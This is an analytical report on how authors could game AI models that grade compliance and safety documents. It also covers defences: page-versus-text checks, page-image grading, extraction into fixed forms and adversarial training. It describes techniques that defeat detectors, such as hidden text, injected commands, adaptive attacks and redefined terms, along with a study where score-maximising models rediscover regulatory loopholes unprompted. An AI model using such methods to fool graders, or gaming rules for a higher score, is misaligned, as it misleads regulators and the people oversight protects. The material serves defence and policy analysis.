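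Kaneko's search optimised the abstracts without distorting them. Three doctoral students rated 64 of them from 0 to 2 for how well they kept the original meaning. The optimised versions averaged 1.7 to 1.8, and ordinary paraphrases averaged 1.5 to 1.8.

### Tuning on one model and submitting to another

Kaneko also measured how well the gains transfer by optimising abstracts against one reviewer and scoring them with others. The original papers averaged 2.7 across five conferences, which use different scales. The last column, calculated from Kaneko's averages, gives the share of the gain that remained when a different reviewer scored the abstracts.

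| Reviewer used for the search | Score from the same reviewer | Score from other reviewers | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.2 | 3.5 | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 61% |

Keeping the model secret would therefore have reduced the author's gain by 39% to 69%. These models are old, but the Oxford team found something similar with newer ones. Its attacks succeeded less often when a different model or review prompt produced the final score, but the successful ones raised ratings by about as much as before. The attacks carried over to larger models in the same family, to models from another company, and to prompts with either no guidance or much more guidance. Searching for wording that worked on several models might have made the attacks transfer better, but the program did not do this.

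Part of the gain disappeared when Kaneko had a model paraphrase the optimised abstract again before review, so the advantage must depend partly on exact phrases, which a different reviewer may not favour.

### Turning a weakness into a strength

The program in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* increased praise more often than it softened criticism. The new reviews were more positive about the paper's strengths in 86.1% of rounds. Criticism became milder in 68.4% of rounds and harsher in the rest. In 15.8% of the rounds that raised the score, the reviewer also became more critical of the paper's weaknesses.

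When any grader combines many considerations into one number, enough praise can outweigh a serious defect. That may be reasonable in scientific review, since a brilliant paper can have flaws, but under the AI Act a good chapter on record-keeping doesn't make up for a lack of human oversight.

In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored a paper 3 and criticised its two test datasets as too few for a leading conference. The program rewrote the paper to describe the same two datasets as "complementary data regimes". The reviewer then repeated the phrase as a strength and softened its criticism. The program also added an acknowledgement of some minor limitations, and the new review criticised those. By the end, three of the six original weaknesses had disappeared from the review, the other three had become milder, and the score had risen to 6, although the experiments had not changed.

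Some of the edits the program permits change more than presentation. One strategy removes text likely to hurt the paper, including direct admissions that the experiments are insufficient. The data stay the same, but the reader loses a warning that the author thought necessary. Deleting such an admission from a compliance document could be a material omission. Because the program allows these deletions, not all of the reported average gain of 1.21 points comes from rewriting that preserves content in the sense used here.

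Rewording also had limits. When a paper's weakness was a concrete gap, such as a missing real-world test, scores levelled off at about 5.0 to 5.5, which may or may not be enough, depending on the pass mark.

### Feedback that leads to repairs

An author can also use a grader's feedback to fix the work. Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *AppliedScientist*, gave an AI system the text and code of 30 ICLR papers, 25 rejected and five accepted as borderline cases. In each of five rounds, the system received a review and could then run experiments, add comparisons, correct the code and rewrite the paper, but it had to keep the paper's central idea. The AI reviewer read each version with no memory of earlier ones.

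The system resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution, such as missing comparisons or weak evidence, but only 2 of 18 weaknesses in the idea itself, such as a lack of novelty. The team classed unclear writing and unsupported claims as execution problems, and a system can fix those by editing, so the 128 fixes were not all new experiments.

The remaining objections about novelty were mostly well founded. Of the 17 left at the end, 14 cited specific earlier work. The team looked up all 23 cited papers and found that every one existed and supported the objection. This reviewer could search about a million papers, which may be one reason it was hard to persuade. A grader that reads only the provider's own file can't check claims against outside sources in this way.

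Scores rose by an average of 1.16 points under the system's own reviewer. Stanford Reviewer, an outside system that had not guided the revisions, recorded a gain of 0.65. The outside score is better evidence that the papers improved, though both figures count the best version of each paper.

The gain of 1.16 points from real revisions is almost the same as the 1.21 points that *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* reports without any new experiments, though the comparison is inexact because the papers and reviewers differ. Even so, a regulator could not tell from a one-point rise in a provider's score whether the system had improved. AppliedScientist needed about nine hours of computing and $65 per paper, while the Oxford program needed five minutes and $1. The difference in time and money would be far larger for a company that has to change a product, retrain staff and accept slower lending.

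### The credit-scoring provider's next draft

Suppose a private grader gives the credit-scoring provider's chapter on human oversight a score of 2 because of the 40-second limit. The provider could treat the score as a fault report, as AppliedScientist would. It could extend the limit, time some officers at work and add the results to the chapter.

Or the provider could keep the forty-second limit and rewrite the document. It might number the abilities listed in Article 14 and put one software feature under each. It might make figures it already has more prominent, such as the number of officers who completed training. It might describe the time limit as a deliberate choice that gives applicants prompt decisions, and volunteer a trivial shortcoming, such as a user manual in only two languages, for the grader to flag. Every fact would still be in the document, and the provider could submit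 whichever draft scored highest.

Nobody has run this experiment on a compliance grader, and some of the results from peer review may not carry over. Novelty stance had one of the largest effects on papers, but novelty doesn't count toward compliance with the AI Act. Assessing compliance with Article 14 is also a narrower task than judging whether a paper deserves publication. The effect of evidence framing seems more likely to carry over, because compliance grading also involves judging how convincing the evidence is.

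Graders may be harder to influence when they answer narrow questions. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026) had 11 open models decide whether a table or figure from a scientific paper supported a single claim. Rewriting the claim rarely changed their accuracy significantly. A bold claim is harder to support when the checker has to compare it with a number, and rewriting claims to impress reviewers tended to backfire. It made six of the models significantly less likely to accept true claims.

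By contrast, cautious wording made all 11 models more likely to accept false claims, by 2 to 9 percentage points. Some of this increase is reasonable, because "roughly 30%" is compatible with more data than "30%". Wu and colleagues did not search for wording that would fool the models, so an author who did might fool them more often.

For the credit-scoring provider, such a check could compare the claim that officers have time to open the applicant's file with the software's log of how long each case stayed open. Adding a list of features or a paragraph about prompt decisions would not change the logged times. The provider might do best to make the claim vaguer, for instance by writing that officers "normally have adequate time", which no single log entry would contradict.

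## What a gamed grader would do to audits of AI developers

A claim as vague as "normally have adequate time" would be just as hard to check in an AI developer's safety documents. California and the European Union already require the largest developers to write these documents, and Illinois will require yearly outside audits from 2028.

### What developers have to write

California's SB 53 applies mainly to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. According to a guide by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, these companies must publish a safety framework and can be fined for breaking it. They must also publish a transparency report with every new model that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk.

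The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold for general-purpose models, normally 10²⁵ operations. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed a Code of Practice that sets out one way to comply. They must send a safety framework to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models. Before each model goes on the EU market, they must also send a report justifying why the model's risks are acceptable.

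| Rule | Main documents | Who receives or checks them | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Framework, transparency reports, summaries of risks from internal use | The public; a state emergency office receives the summaries | In force since January 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | Framework, model reports | The AI Office | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | As in California, with a more detailed framework | The public | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
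| Illinois's SB 315 | As in California, plus a yearly audit report | An independent auditor; state agencies receive a redacted report | Signed in July 2026; framework and audit duties start on 1 January 2028 |

Shortly before Illinois adopted its law, the law firm Akerman noted that neither California nor New York had a clear way to verify that developers follow their frameworks. The EU has stronger tools. According to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), the Commission can evaluate models itself and restrict access to them. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

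Even so, the EU relies heavily on what developers write about themselves. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter from civil society groups and researchers, who object that the most demanding duties depend on providers' self-declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing use and test results.

### Audits of procedure

Illinois goes further than California and New York by requiring large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). METR points out that this is an audit of procedure. The auditor checks whether the developer wrote, published and followed its framework and published the required reports, but does not have to judge whether the developer's models are safe. A false pass would mean that the developer had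 broken its own rules and the auditor had missed it.

Language models could do some of this work, such as reading a framework to check that it covers every required topic. Checking that the developer followed the framework requires comparing it with internal records, which the developer also writes.

Illinois lets developers protect their secrets by requiring auditors to work on site at the developer and by restricting copies. An auditor under those conditions might be unable to send records to an outside AI service and have to use a model the developer provides. Several of the companies under audit also make the leading models, so a developer's own product could grade its records. The audit report has to describe the audit's methodology, which should reveal such an arrangement, but the public sees only a redacted version.

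Some outside audits may start well before 2028. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. The agreement is nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026).

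Congress is also considering three proposals, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that the FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act would both rely on independent verification organisations. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before a developer could release an advanced model, which would make a favourable verdict much more valuable. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before deployment. Developers would gain less from polishing their documents if evaluators tested the models directly.

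### Agencies that already read with models

The AI Office does not appear to have said publicly whether it uses language models to grade developers' documents. METR's guide mentions no rule in Illinois about auditors using them. The Commission plans to automate one form under the AI Act, a template for assessing how a high-risk system affects fundamental rights. Uuk describes what seems to be a tool for filling in the assessment, and does not indicate that it would also judge the answers.

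Medicine is a clearer example. The FDA, the US agency that approves drugs and medical devices, launched an AI assistant called Elsa in June 2025. In December 2025 it gave its staff AI agents to help with pre-market reviews, inspections and other work. In May 2026 it combined more than 40 sources of application and submission data and began connecting Elsa to the combined data, so staff could query files without uploading them. According to Sidley's *FDA’s Elsa at Eleven Months*, the US health secretary testified that more than 90% of the agency's reviewers now use AI.

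The FDA describes Elsa as a tool for searching, drafting and analysing data, and says that human experts verify all inputs, analysis and outputs. Elsa is not known to be a grader in the sense used here, but a summary can mislead an official almost as easily as a score can. If Elsa left a weakness out of its summary of a long application, the official might never look for it.

Lawyers already advise companies to write with Elsa, the FDA's AI tool, in mind. In *FDA's AI Tool Can Now Review Your Submission in Six Minutes*, Wagner tells companies to assume that AI will analyse their filings and to make them "AI-ready". The headline overstates the speed, because the six minutes applies only to certain tasks that used to take two or three days. Wagner sensibly recommends using consistent terms, adding clear cross-references, and making sure that conclusions trace back to the data. The law firm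 Hogan Lovells also expects consistency and traceability to matter more.

All of this would also help a human reader, so it is legitimate rewriting. Wagner also recommends tracking changes to Elsa's underlying model, such as the one in March 2026. A company might need that information to challenge a decision, but it could also use it to tune its documents to the model.

### Vague promises

Human graders already find safety frameworks hard to judge. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies for the non-profit SaferAI, using 65 weighted criteria, each with a checklist and a scale from 0% to 100%. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The scores are low partly because the criteria come from industries with high standards, such as aviation and nuclear power.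 Anthropic has since replaced its framework.

Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development, which makes it hard for an auditor to find that a company broke a commitment. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Their thresholds often depend on words like "severe", with no condition that an outsider could check.

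The state laws may encourage this vagueness, because a company can be fined for breaking a clear promise. SaferAI's scoring discourages it by giving firm commitments more credit. A company that wanted both a good grade and an easy audit would try to sound firm without promising anything specific.

Wording can affect which company scores higher. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, which considers a wider range of evidence, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their own focus on explicit commitments, because Google DeepMind's framework contains more discretionary phrases.

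Changing "may" to "will" in a framework creates a new promise, so it is not content-preserving rewriting. But the change has no consequences until somebody checks whether the company keeps the promise. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework included a commitment to share evaluation results.

The scale also leaves room for judgement. A criterion earns 25% if the framework addresses it partially, with "limited information", and 50% if it addresses it moderately, with "decent information". Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary is not always sharp. A few sentences of filler written to match the rubric might raise a language model's grade from one level to the next, though nobody has tested this on safety frameworks.

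SaferAI published more than 100,000 words of reasoning and suggestions, covering every company on every criterion. This lets outsiders check the scores, but it also shows companies in detail how to write a framework that scores well. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues disclose this. The help may simply have produced a better framework, but few companies can get advice from the people who will grade them.

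Stelling and colleagues accept that they may underrate companies with good practices and thin documentation, and overrate companies that promise a lot and do little. They write that outsiders can't tell these cases apart without independent audits. A language model that read only the same frameworks couldn't either.

### One hundred documents

Suppose a regulator receives 100 documents, 40 of them deficient. Its grader correctly fails 36 of the 40 and wrongly fails 6 of the 60 sound ones. Developers then rewrite 18 of those 36 deficient documents without fixing any of the deficiencies, and 6 of the 18 then pass. The number of deficient documents that pass rises from 4 to 10.

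| | Before rewriting | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Sound documents that pass | 54 | 54 |
| Deficient documents that pass | 4 | 10 |
| All documents that pass | 58 | 64 |
| Deficient share of passes | 6.9% | 15.6% |

The number of false passes after rewriting is

F = m + c × r × s

Here m is the number of deficient documents that the grader misses at first, c is the number it catches, r is the share of caught documents that the authors rewrite, and s is the share of rewritten documents that pass. In this case, F = 4 + 36 × ½ × ⅓ = 10.

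These numbers are invented, and s is especially uncertain. The peer-review experiments mostly measured whether a score rose, which is easier than raising it past a pass mark. But the formula shows why a grader's accuracy on untouched documents can be misleading. A grader that caught 39 of the 40 deficient documents at first would still end up passing 7.5 of them on average, and one that caught all 40 would end up passing nearly 7. Keeping the original grader but reducing s from a third to a tenth would bring the average below 6.

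The regulator might not notice the problem. The pass rate would rise from 58% to 64%, which could look like better compliance. If the regulator retested the grader on the original documents, the grader would still catch 90% of the deficient ones.

An average over 100 documents is more useful for the many providers of high-risk systems in the EU than for the few companies that build the most advanced models. Those companies have only a dozen frameworks to check, so a single false pass could matter more than the average.

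### Costs to honest authors and human reviewers

Rewriting also hurts companies that don't do it. If a regulator notices that scores have risen and raises its pass mark, the first sound documents to fail will be those that nobody tuned. The six honest providers whose documents failed in the example would have good reason to start tuning theirs.

Candid AI developers may lose the most, because graders may mark down cautious wording, as AI reviewers of scientific papers did. If a developer responded by removing failed tests and unmeasured risks from its system card, customers and outside researchers would also lose that information.

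Documents may also become more alike. DG CNECT, the Commission's department for digital policy, published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which includes a detailed checklist for one measure of the Code. The measure requires a developer to allocate responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The checklist should help honest developers, but if every developer had a model write its chapter from it, the chapters would look much the same whether or not anyone with those responsibilities could stop a release. Officials would then have fewer unusual details to follow up.

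Human review is the usual safeguard, but the grader's score can influence the reviewer. An official who sees a score of 4 before opening a file may read it less suspiciously than one who has seen no score. Suppose an official rereads every document that passed in the example. If the official would spot half of the ten false passes without seeing the scores, five would remain. If seeing the high scores made the official half as likely to spot each one, seven or eight would remain. The size of this effect on compliance officials is unknown.

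### Models that find loopholes

A company could also game a rule without meaning to, by asking a model for whatever scores highest. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model trained to maximize its score would discover loopholes. They built 72 simulated rule systems, 32 of them based on real regulations whose loopholes had later been closed, such as a US rule on share trading by company insiders. They removed each fix to see whether the model would find the loophole again.

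The model, Qwen3 30B, received the rules and the scoring rubric and proposed a plan. Nobody told it to look for loopholes. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, translated the plan into actions, worked out their consequences and scored the result. The reward for a valid plan was

R = η + q

The first term, η, was 1 if the plan beat the best score so far and 0.5 otherwise. The second term, q, ranged from 0 to 1 depending on how the plan ranked against others in the same batch. A plan that broke the rules earned nothing. Whenever Qwen found a loophole, the team's program added a rule that closed it, so Qwen had to find another.

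On average, the trained model rediscovered 61% of the historical loopholes, and 91% of its strategies matched a known one. Sampling many plans from the untrained model found 54% of the loopholes, so a company might not need to train a model at all. Qwen may have remembered some of the loopholes, because the team took them from sources such as news reports and policy documents that could have been in its training data. The match counts also depend on Gemini's judgments, which agreed with human labels on 93 of 100 sampled pairs.

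The study did not test a document grader, and Qwen chose actions, not wording. But a model that helps with compliance could choose both. For the credit-scoring provider, it might propose keeping every case formally open for ten minutes while hiding the applicant's file after forty seconds. The provider could then truthfully report ten minutes per case. A human reading that chapter would be as likely as a language model to miss this.

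Liu and colleagues found that models' built-in refusals offered little protection, because the models tended to refuse openly harmful requests but rarely objected when the task was simply to get a high score. Closing one loophole also pushed the search towards subtler ones, so a regulator that amended its rubric after each trick might face a long series of new ones. AI developers are unusually well placed to exploit such loopholes, because they already have the staff and computing power to train models against a private grader.

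### The case for using graders anyway

Human audits have many of the same problems. Enron's accounts passed audits by Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's largest accounting firms, before the company collapsed in 2001. In Illinois, the developer will choose its own auditor. The law bars the auditor from having a financial interest in the developer or accepting payment that depends on the findings, but an auditor that wants to be rehired still has a reason to be lenient. Human experts also disagree with each other, as they often did over the AI Act excerpts.

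Human reviewers are also slow and expensive. R Street Institute's *From Queue to Quality* notes that the FDA took nearly five years to decide on applications for ZYN nicotine pouches. R Street, a think tank that favours faster approval of such products, wants AI to check whether files are complete, find evidence in thousands of pages, compare tables and verify calculations. People would still decide whether a study is trustworthy. These narrow checks would probably be harder to game than a single overall score.

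Even a gamed grader could be better than the realistic alternative. Suppose the regulator in the example had no grader and only enough staff to read 20 of the 100 documents, picked at random. The staff would see about 8 of the 40 deficient ones. If they caught all 8 and the unread documents passed automatically, 32 deficient documents would pass, compared with 10 under the gamed grader.

This is a strong argument for using graders where there would otherwise be hardly any review, as long as officials don't treat a pass as proof of compliance. But a company can test drafts on a copy of a language model thousands of times, which it can't do with a human auditor. Wording that works on the model may also work in every other document the model grades. A lenient human auditor affects fewer files, and human auditors who have doubts can ask to watch the loan officers work.

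Cost is also a weaker argument for automating audits of the largest AI developers, because there are few of them and they can afford human auditors. The 12 frameworks that SaferAI graded total little more than 100 pages, which one person could read in a few days. The internal records behind them are probably much longer, so a model could save an auditor far more time by finding relevant passages in those records than by grading the frameworks.

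## Defences in document handling and in the grading model

A regulator chooses the file formats, extraction software, prompt and models, so it can make its grader harder to game before any official reads a file. Some of those choices can remove nearly all hidden text. Filler and fluent rewriting are harder to stop because they look like ordinary parts of an honest document.

### Plain formats and mismatched text

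The simplest defence against hidden text is to refuse formats that can hide it. A provider could enter its answers in a web form with one plain-text field per requirement. Plain text has no colours, fonts or layers, so most hiding methods no longer work. A short program can delete the few Unicode characters that have no visible width. But a form excludes the diagrams and tables that assurance cases need, so many regulators will still have to accept PDFs.

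For a PDF, the operator can compare the extracted text with what a person would see. *PhantomLint* first looks for passages close in meaning to ten phrases typical of instructions to a model. It then renders the part of the page where each passage should appear, reads the image with optical character recognition (OCR), and reports any words missing from the image.

The detector found the hidden prompt in all 113 real documents that had one, and raised only three false alarms on 3,257 papers from a machine-learning conference. The perfect detection rate overstates how well the detector works, because the test set came partly from web searches for phrases very similar to those on the detector's list.

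The detector's first step, which looks for instructions, would leave a serious gap in compliance work. A hidden sentence saying that loan officers have ten minutes per case is a claim, so the detector would probably never compare it with the page. A regulator should compare all the text with the page. In a test by Liu and Ming, rendering and reading a whole paper took over 20 seconds, which is trivial for an agency that receives a few hundred files a year. Sorting through OCR errors, which caused all three false alarms, would take more work.

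Liu and Ming also wrote a faster scanner, which takes under 0.3 seconds per paper and looks for file structures that can make the text differ from the page. It flagged all 25 of their own test constructions, which they had written the rules to catch, and five of seven files from another team's toolkit. On about 9,700 ordinary PDFs, it rarely reported hidden or replaced text, but it flagged incomplete font information in 6.8% of academic papers. Liu and Ming inspected 30 of the files flagged for fonts and found all of them harmless, mostly products of the typesetting system TeX. A flag is therefore a reason to compare the text with the page, but weak grounds for accusing anyone.

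Filters built into extraction software are less effective. OpenDataLoader, which advertises protection against hidden prompts, let through 11 of the 25 constructions. The commercial service Kimi removed many hidden paragraphs but usually missed hidden text that was only a few characters attached to a visible line. Even one missed character can matter, since a hidden zero in the credit-scoring provider's file would turn 40 seconds into 400.

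Checks for hidden injections have to run before text extraction, which discards the evidence. Thienpreecha and Subramanian tested detectors on 2,919 generated one-page PDFs, a third of which contained a hidden injection. Meta's PromptGuard, which received only the extracted text, caught 25% of the injections. A detector that also used the file's structure missed 2 of 973. It wrongly flagged 78 harmless files. Its accuracy on matched pairs implies that all 78 were look-alikes made for comparison with the injected files, so the unaltered files seem to have caused no false alarms.

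That detector did worse than chance at identifying acrostics (messages spelled by the first letters of words or lines) when it had not been trained on any. The test also did not include authors who adapted to the detector. Still, fully comparing the page with the text should stop most hidden text, whether it contains commands or false claims. It does not stop filler or rewriting, because the page and the text agree in those cases.

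### Grading images of the page

Grading page images instead of extracted text keeps invisible text from reaching the grader. In *Too Easily Fooled?* (2025), no model could see white text in screenshots, though the team checked only two files. The operator has to convert every page to an image, even in long files. Gemini's web chat, which appeared to read page images, returned none of Liu and Ming's 25 hidden versions in documents of up to 80 pages, but returned 21 of them in a 120-page document.

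Models also follow instructions that people can see less often when they read the document as page images. In *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) put visible commands into 191 documents and asked six small or fast models questions about them, once with the document as text and once as page images. One command was to append a marker to the answer, and another was to replace the answer with a fixed phrase. The researchers used the system prompt to tell the models not to trust the document. The table shows how often the models followed each command. Its last column gives the score with images as a share of the score with text, for clean documents and questions that require combining two passages.

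| Model | Append, text | Append, image | Replace, text | Replace, image | Score kept on two-passage questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 74% | 5% | 99% | 78% | 62% |
| GPT-5 nano | 78% | 0% | 30% | 1% | 89% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 94% | 47% | 31% | 0% | 101% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 65% | 1% | 4% | 0% | 97% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 65% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 101% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 103% |

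Of these commands, the one to replace the answer is the closest to dictating a verdict. When the command was in an image, five of the six models almost never replaced the answer, but Qwen did in 78% of cases. The choice of model can matter more than the format, since Claude Haiku 5.5 ignored nearly all the commands even when they were given as text.

An author who can try several wordings is more likely to succeed. When Liu and colleagues allowed up to eight differently worded commands per document, Qwen and Gemini followed commands to append or reformat almost as often from images as from text, though GPT-5 nano still resisted. Qwen also followed commands more often when the type was larger or the images were sharper, by over 25 percentage points in some comparisons. An operator could use blurrier images as a defence, but Qwen then answered ordinary questions less well.

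The models could often transcribe commands that they did not follow, so poor legibility doesn't explain all of the protection. An operator could therefore ask the same model to report any commands on the page, and pass the file to an official if it reports one.

Models also make errors when reading images. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 recent models 544 questions that are easy for people, and mistakes of visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). But the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, although the team had kept only questions that some earlier model had got wrong.

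The questions show scenes such as coffee mugs and neon signs, and few resemble pages of documentation. But a grader needs some of the same skills to follow the arrows in a safety argument or match a figure to its row in a table. Kelly and colleagues also measured how often a model got every attempt right on a set of four closely related visual questions. GPT-6.2 Astra did so for 90% of the sets and Claude Fable 5.2 for 62%. More reasoning raised Gemini 4 Carbon's rate only from 67% to 70% on visual tasks, but from 55% to 98% on mathematical and symbolic ones. *HumanSightBench* (2026) tested eight models on other visual questions that people can solve, and the best reached only 65.6% even with three tries.

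Grading from page images keeps out text that people can't see and weakens visible commands to the grader, but it doesn't change the effect of filler or fluent prose. An author might also move an unfavourable fact from a sentence into a crowded chart, where the grader may miss it. It seems safest to check the file's text against the page images, grade the text, and send figures to a person or a separate check.

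### Separating instructions from the document

An operator can mark where the document begins and ends, repeat the task after the document, run a separate detector before grading, or use a model trained to put the operator's instructions first. Many of these methods do very well on lists of known attacks, but such lists are a poor guide to what a determined author could do.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against attackers who adapted to each one. A program proposed an attack and revised it after observing the result. In some tests, the program also trained the model that wrote the proposals. Over 500 people took part in a parallel competition. The table gives results for defences against prompt injection.

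| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text in the prompt with special delimiters | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's task after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Check the text with a separate detector | Above 90% |
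| PIGuard | Checks the text with a separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model again with a different task and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

Fixed attacks had succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time against the first two defences and 2% against MetaSecAlign. Where the team tested both people and the search program on the same tasks, the program succeeded in 69% of cases and the people, as a group, succeeded in all of them.

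Most of these tests involved AI agents that could send messages or change files, and the attackers had large budgets and detailed feedback. A provider would not normally see the confidence score of a regulator's detector, but it can download some of these detectors and test its documents against them. A regulator therefore has a reason to keep its choice of detector private or train its own.

Other results vary with the strength of the attacker. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested several defences for a small Qwen model and took the most successful attack on each. On average, these attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when they were fixed and 41.8% when they adapted to the defence. *PromptArmor* (2025) describes a guardrail that kept its own error rates and the success of attacks low against an automated attack that adapted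 to it. This is a counter-example, but it covers only one automated method, and people often get past defences that stop automated attacks.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups with more than 20,000 adaptive attacks designed to make a model reveal secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that worked was ordinary code that checked each response before delivery, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. This works because the code can match each response against a known secret. Code can't detect an undeserved score of 4 in this way, but it can reject a score outside the scale or check that every passage the grader quotes appears in the file.

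Data Sentinel is a defence that looks for text that makes a model abandon its assigned task. Nasr and colleagues got past it by keeping the form of the task and redefining some of its terms. This attack is particularly relevant to graders because compliance documents define terms all the time. A provider could define "effective oversight" as the presence of an override button, and a grader that adopted the definition would apply the provider's rule instead of Article 14. No detector could ban definitions, so the operator's prompt should define the important terms and state that the document cannot change them.

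Technical documentation contains many legitimate instructions, such as steps for staff to follow. A detector that looks for commands would have to distinguish these from commands to the grader, so it may raise more false alarms on this documentation than on scientific papers.

Instead of looking for suspicious words, an operator can test whether the verdict is stable. Gharami, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT*, a paper about manipulated peer review, propose making k slightly altered copies of the input, for example by paraphrasing or shuffling it, and calculating

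Γ = (1/k) × Σ d(y, yⱼ)

Here y is the original output, yⱼ is the output for altered copy j, and d measures how much they differ. A high Γ means small changes in wording alter the result, which might indicate an injection that depends on exact phrases. It might also mean that an honest document is close to the pass mark, so a high value should lead to a closer look, not rejection, as Gharami and colleagues propose.

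Detectors and delimiters are still worth having because they are inexpensive and block crude attempts, which include most of those found so far in papers and court filings. They offer little protection against a skilled author with time to practise. They also miss filler and fluent rewriting, because they are designed to stop commands and neither contains any.

### Training graders on manipulated text

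Adversarial training shows a model manipulated texts during training and penalises it for falling for them. Tamber and colleagues applied it in February 2026 to the three kinds of scoring model they had attacked. For each text x they made a manipulated version x′ and, for most attacks, added this penalty to the usual training objective:

w × max(0, s(x′) − s(x))²

s is the model's score and w sets the strength of the training. The penalty is zero unless the manipulation raises the score. The table shows attack success before and after training that combined several methods.

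| Attack | Retriever | Reranker | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspellings, repeated words and similar edits | 99.7% → 93.5% | 94.2% → 80.8% | 93.3% → 62.7% |
| Word swaps guided by the model's internals | 100% → 100% | 97.9% → 94.5% | 95.3% → 64.7% |
| Plausible word swaps | 100% → 100% | 93.8% → 92.4% | 99.3% → 97.0% |
| Adding an unrelated sentence | 31.2% → 10.4% | 21.1% → 0.3% | 2.3% → 0.03% |

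The training was very good at stopping added sentences but poor at stopping plausible word swaps, though it made the swaps slower to find. For the reward model, the average search lengthened from 49 rounds to 83. Ordinary performance changed little, improving slightly for the retriever and reranker and falling from 63.3 to 62.9 for the reward model.

Protection against one attack often failed to carry over to another. Training the reranker only on inserted text raised the success rate of misspellings and repeated words from 94.2% to 96.2%. Training it only on misspellings and repeated words raised the success rate of added sentences from 21.1% to 23.0%. MetaSecAlign failed almost completely against new attacks, a more extreme case of the same problem.

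The team also used the hardened reward models to train chatbots, which is the closest of these tests to a provider training a model against a private grader. A judge preferred these chatbots' answers in 46.5% of comparisons and those of a chatbot trained with an ordinary reward model in 42.5%, with the rest ties. Hardening the reward model therefore seems to reduce this kind of gaming slightly.

A general-purpose model with a rubric in its prompt may respond differently to such training. For a compliance grader, x′ could be a chapter with added filler, or one that states the same facts more persuasively. The results for added sentences suggest that the training might work well on filler, although filler matched to the rubric is harder to recognise than a sentence on an unrelated topic.

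To train a grader to resist manipulative rewriting, the operator would need many pairs of documents that experts agree contain the same facts. If the manipulated version in a pair were clearer than the original, the grader would learn to ignore good writing. If a regulator trains its own grader and keeps it private, however, the provider has no exact copy to practise on.

### Scoring extracted facts instead of prose

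The most direct defence against fluent rewriting is to keep the prose away from the scoring model. One model extracts the document's claims into a fixed form, and a second model scores only the completed form. Rewriting the document can't raise its score if the extracted form stays the same, apart from random variation between runs.

For the credit-scoring provider, a form for Article 14 could ask who reviews cases, how many seconds they have, whether they see the reasons for a score, and how they override it. The time field should read "40 seconds" for both the first draft and the rewritten one, even if the rewritten draft puts the figure in a table and calls it a review window. The field on whether reviewers see the reasons would read "not stated" for both. If the provider wrote instead that officers "normally have adequate time", the time field would also read "not stated", and the operator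 could treat that as a failure to answer.

Most filler would disappear as well, because a paragraph on the importance of human judgement fits none of the form's fields. Hidden text would remain a problem because the extracting model still reads the file. A false claim that no person can see could go straight into the form, and an injected instruction could change what the model enters. The operator would still need to compare the file's text with the visible page before extraction.

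The evidence for this defence is indirect. When Kaneko had a model paraphrase optimised abstracts before review, the abstracts lost part of their advantage, and a fixed form should remove more of the original wording than a paraphrase does. Tamber and colleagues tried a related defence, training their models to give paraphrases of a text similar scores, but it gave little protection. Their attacks swapped or inserted words, however, so the result is weak evidence about persuasive rewriting.

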